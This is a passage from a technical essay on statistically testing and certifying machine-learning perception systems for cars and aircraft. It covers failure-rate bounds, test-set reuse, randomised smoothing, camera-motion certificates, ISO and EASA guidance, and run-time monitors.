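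The upper limit on the failure rate also applies only to the distribution that the tester sampled. Leclerc and colleagues found that results on renderings and photographs sometimes disagree, so the real failure rate can be far higher than a limit calculated from simulator runs.

The runs must also be independent. Three thousand consecutive video frames, at 30 per second, show 100 seconds of one drive and may count for little more than a single run. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) adds that the usual calculations assume a constant failure rate, which a software update or a new environment can change. Retraining is such an update, so the old detector's failure-free runs don't count as evidence that the new one is safe.

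Earlier evidence can shorten a road test if the engineers state how much they trust it. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes a cautious way to do this. Suppose engineers are 90% confident before the test that a car fails a hundred times less often than the permitted rate p. For the other 10%, they assume a failure rate just above p. They need about 0.75/p failure-free miles to reach 95% confidence, a quarter of the usual 3/p. Failure-free simulated runs can raise the initial confidence, but they justify 90% only if the simulator reproduces the failures that matter on the road.

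### Tests that guided the retraining

Once a detector has trained on the images it got wrong, getting them right is weak evidence that the underlying weakness is gone. Even a test set kept out of training becomes less reliable if the engineer uses its results to decide what to change or which version to keep.

Suppose ten versions of a detector all fail in 0.1% of runs, and each gets a fresh test of 3,000 runs. Each version has a 5% chance of a clean result, so the chance that at least one gets a clean result is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. An engineer who retrains until a test comes out clean, and reports only that test, would overstate the evidence. To keep the total risk of a false claim at 5%, the engineer can allow each test a risk of 0.5%. This raises the upper limit on the failure rate after n clean runs from 3/n to 5.3/n, so each test needs 5,300 clean runs to support a claim that the rate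 is below 0.1%.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives a similar warning in its March 2024 concept paper on machine learning. If a developer changes the data or the training after a test, the test set may no longer be valid, and the developer may need a new, independent one. The engineer should therefore use one set of images to guide the loop and leave another untouched until the final version is ready.

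### Weighting a biased search

A tester can still estimate the failure rate in use from a biased search by weighting each failure by p(v)/q(v), where p(v) is the probability of its setting v in use and q(v) is its probability in the search. But the estimate is unreliable if the search rarely tries common conditions. Suppose noon makes up half of all driving but only one in 1,000 draws. If a search of 1,000 draws includes one noon image, a failure on that image has a weight of 500 and adds 50 percentage points to the estimate, while noon adds nothing if the model gets the image right.

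A simple remedy is to take half of the draws from the search and half from ordinary driving conditions. Then q(v) is at least half of p(v), no weight exceeds 2, and n clean runs give an upper bound of 6/n on the failure rate in use. With 3,000 clean runs, the bound is 0.2%, compared with 0.1% under ordinary sampling. But if the search half concentrates on a stretch of dusk that makes up 0.1% of driving, the test includes about 1,500 images of it, rather than the roughly three that ordinary sampling would include.

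The engineer should stop adjusting the search before drawing the settings for this test, so that q is known. Images from a gradient attack can't be used here, because the attack follows a path instead of drawing settings with known probabilities. The engineer also needs realistic values of p(v), and these have to come from records of where and when people drive.

### Certificates for brightness

A test checks individual settings, whereas a certificate covers every setting in a range. Randomised smoothing is one way to obtain a certificate for brightness. In *TSS* (2020), the software first estimates probabilities from random samples and then applies a mathematical condition for robustness. For a brightness shift, the procedure is:

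1. Make many copies of an image and shift the brightness of each by a random amount, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
2. Run the classifier on every copy and take the most common answer. This vote replaces the classifier's single answer.
3. From the votes, calculate a lower limit P₁ on the probability of the winning answer and an upper limit P₂ on that of the runner-up.
4. Calculate the certified range, r = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(P₁) − Φ⁻¹(P₂)], where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations.

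If σ is 0.1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, P₁ is 0.9 and P₂ is 0.1, then r is 0.13, so no uniform shift of up to 0.13 in either direction can change the vote. Because the probabilities are estimated from samples, the certificate holds with a chosen confidence, such as 99.9%.

Widening the range takes much more computation. If all of 1,000 copies get the same answer, the range at that confidence is about 0.25. If all of 100,000 copies do, it is about 0.38, so a hundred times the computation extends the range by only half. The certificate also assumes that brightness shifts add up, which is false where pixels clip. And a uniform shift doesn't reproduce the shadows and street lamps of a real dusk.

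*GSmooth* (2022) extends smoothing to more complicated changes, but for pixelation and most kinds of blur it certifies fewer images correctly than for rotation. *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (2024) starts from several altered copies of an image, such as a darker one and a hazier one, and covers every blend of them. This suits brightness, contrast and dust on the lens, but not viewpoint, because blending images from two camera positions produces a double exposure instead of the view from between them.

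### Certificates for camera motion

In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) certify classifiers against camera motion for flat scenes, such as a traffic sign or a runway. They note that pixel-wise smoothing, an earlier method, needs a three-dimensional point cloud of the scene. Their method uses the homography to express each pixel's value as a function of the camera's movement, then encloses that function between straight-line segments.

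The enclosure is valid between the sampled positions because the software also calculates how fast the pixel can change. If a pixel's value is 0.50 at a camera angle of 1 degree and can't change by more than 0.2 per degree, it must stay between 0.48 and 0.52 for the next tenth of a degree. A solver then checks whether any image within all these limits could change the classifier's answer.

The team tried this on 100 images from each of three standard collections. The table shows the share of images certified.

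| Camera movement | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll (tilt to one side), up to 5° | 61% | 69% | 0% |
| Pitch (up or down), up to 5° | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Yaw (left or right), up to 5° | 25% | 7% | 0% |
| Shift along one axis, up to 1 m | 50–73% | 21–83% | 0% |

The certified share of the digits under yaw was 76% at 1 degree and zero at 10 degrees. The limits also admit images that no camera movement would produce, so an image can lack a certificate without being a failure. On the traffic signs, 178 checks timed out, and the solver took an average of 89 minutes on a laptop.

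Durand and colleagues also tested a classifier that tells pilots whether a runway is visible. They could certify 16% of the images for camera shifts of 10 centimetres and 1% for rotations of 1 degree. An aircraft approaching at 70 metres per second covers 10 centimetres in less than two milliseconds, so these ranges are far too small to prove that an approach is safe. But the network had not been trained for robustness, and such training might widen the ranges.

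Each certificate also applies to only one image. To estimate how often the classifier is robust, an engineer has to sample images at random, so the 3/n limit applies again. Certificates are therefore most useful for ruling out failures between tested settings.

### Standards for cars

Three international standards address different parts of road vehicle safety. ISO 26262 covers faults in electrical and electronic systems, such as a broken sensor (*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, 2025). ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as a low sun shining into a working camera. ISO/PAS 8800 builds on both with guidance on AI.

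ISO 21448 groups driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers must make the known hazardous scenarios acceptably safe and argue that the risk from unknown ones is low. The loop helps directly with known hazards and can reveal some of the unknown ones. If a search finds that the detector misses pedestrians in front of a low sun, the developers can retrain it or forbid its use in those conditions.

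A list of discovered failures doesn't show how many kinds remain, but random tests can give a rough idea. The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next run will reveal a new kind of failure by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of runs. If six kinds each appeared once in 2,000 runs, that chance is about 0.3%. The estimate applies only to conditions that the tests could produce.

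ISO/PAS 8800 describes a repeated cycle of safety requirements, data management, model development and testing. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), the sources for the requirements include weaknesses found during operation, so failure cases from the loop could inform them too. But *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) argues that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already translated the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component, and that this assumption doesn't hold for cars that drive themselves under limited conditions.

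An error rate per image is also hard to relate to crashes. Missing a pedestrian in one frame may be harmless, but missing the same person for a second at 50 km/h uses up 14 metres of braking distance. *The missing link* (2021) therefore proposes a template for safety arguments built on "hazardous misperception patterns", which are error patterns that can endanger the vehicle. Engineers could use these patterns as the loop's failure criterion instead of counting every wrong bounding box.

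### Guidance for aircraft

EASA's concept paper covers systems that assist pilots or work with them, and it is more specific about data. Developers should state the ranges of conditions the model must handle, which can include a camera's brightness and contrast. One suggested check is to divide the space of these conditions into cells and count the images in each. The test images should ideally be real, with synthetic ones added where appropriate.

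The paper also calls for a limit on how much worse the model may do in use than in development, but for large networks the theoretical limits are often too loose to be useful. One formula it gives depends on the model's complexity, measured by its VC dimension. For a model with a VC dimension of one million, trained on ten million images, the formula allows a gap of about 55 percentage points. EASA accepts that developers can calculate a limit from a large test set instead.

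It suggests using formal methods to find inputs that fool a model and then retraining on them, which is a version of the loop. But it says formal methods are limited to local evaluations for now, as the small ranges for camera motion illustrate. It also rules out models that keep learning in service.

In June 2026, EASA (2026) proposed a third issue of its guidance that adds advanced automation, including operations with no person present. A separate EASA proposal gives detailed specifications in response to the EU's AI Act. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply this framework to individual fields of aviation. Developers still have to work out much of the method. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds little guidance on turning assumptions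 about operation into requirements for the model, such as how many images of a runway at dawn are enough.

### Operating limits and run-time monitors

When retraining doesn't remove a weakness, the developer can restrict where the system operates. After retraining, an aircraft using TaxiNet still strayed several metres from the centreline at the runway intersection. A suitable limit would return control to the pilot before the intersection. The loop helps developers set such limits by showing where failures begin, but the aircraft or car must also be able to detect when it is reaching one.

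That is the job of a run-time monitor, software that checks the system while it operates. EASA's concept paper describes three kinds of check:

- whether the inputs are within the stated conditions, such as a permitted range of brightness
- whether the outputs are within the expected performance limits
- whether the model's confidence is high enough

A monitor that checks average brightness can miss glare that hides one pedestrian, and one that checks the model's confidence can miss confident errors. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) argues that its monitor can serve as a safety mechanism under ISO 26262 and support compliance with ISO/PAS 8800. But a monitor can fail too, as in the Tesla crashes that NHTSA is investigating, so it needs separate evidence that it works.

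The loop can supply part of that evidence, because testing a monitor requires many failures. If a monitor catches all 300 failures in a random sample, it probably misses fewer than 1% of failures overall. At a failure rate of 0.1%, random testing would need about 300,000 runs to produce 300 failures. A biased search finds failures faster, but the tester has to weight them by how often they would occur in use and leave out any used to design the monitor.

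The monitor must also leave time to respond. At 100 km/h, a driver who needs five seconds to take over travels about 140 metres in that time, so a warning 50 metres before a stopped vehicle comes too late. Tests should record when each warning comes and count late ones as failures. After release, the developer has to keep checking whether conditions have changed. EASA (2026) advises aviation authorities to ask how applicants will detect declining performance, changes in the data and unexpected behaviour in service.
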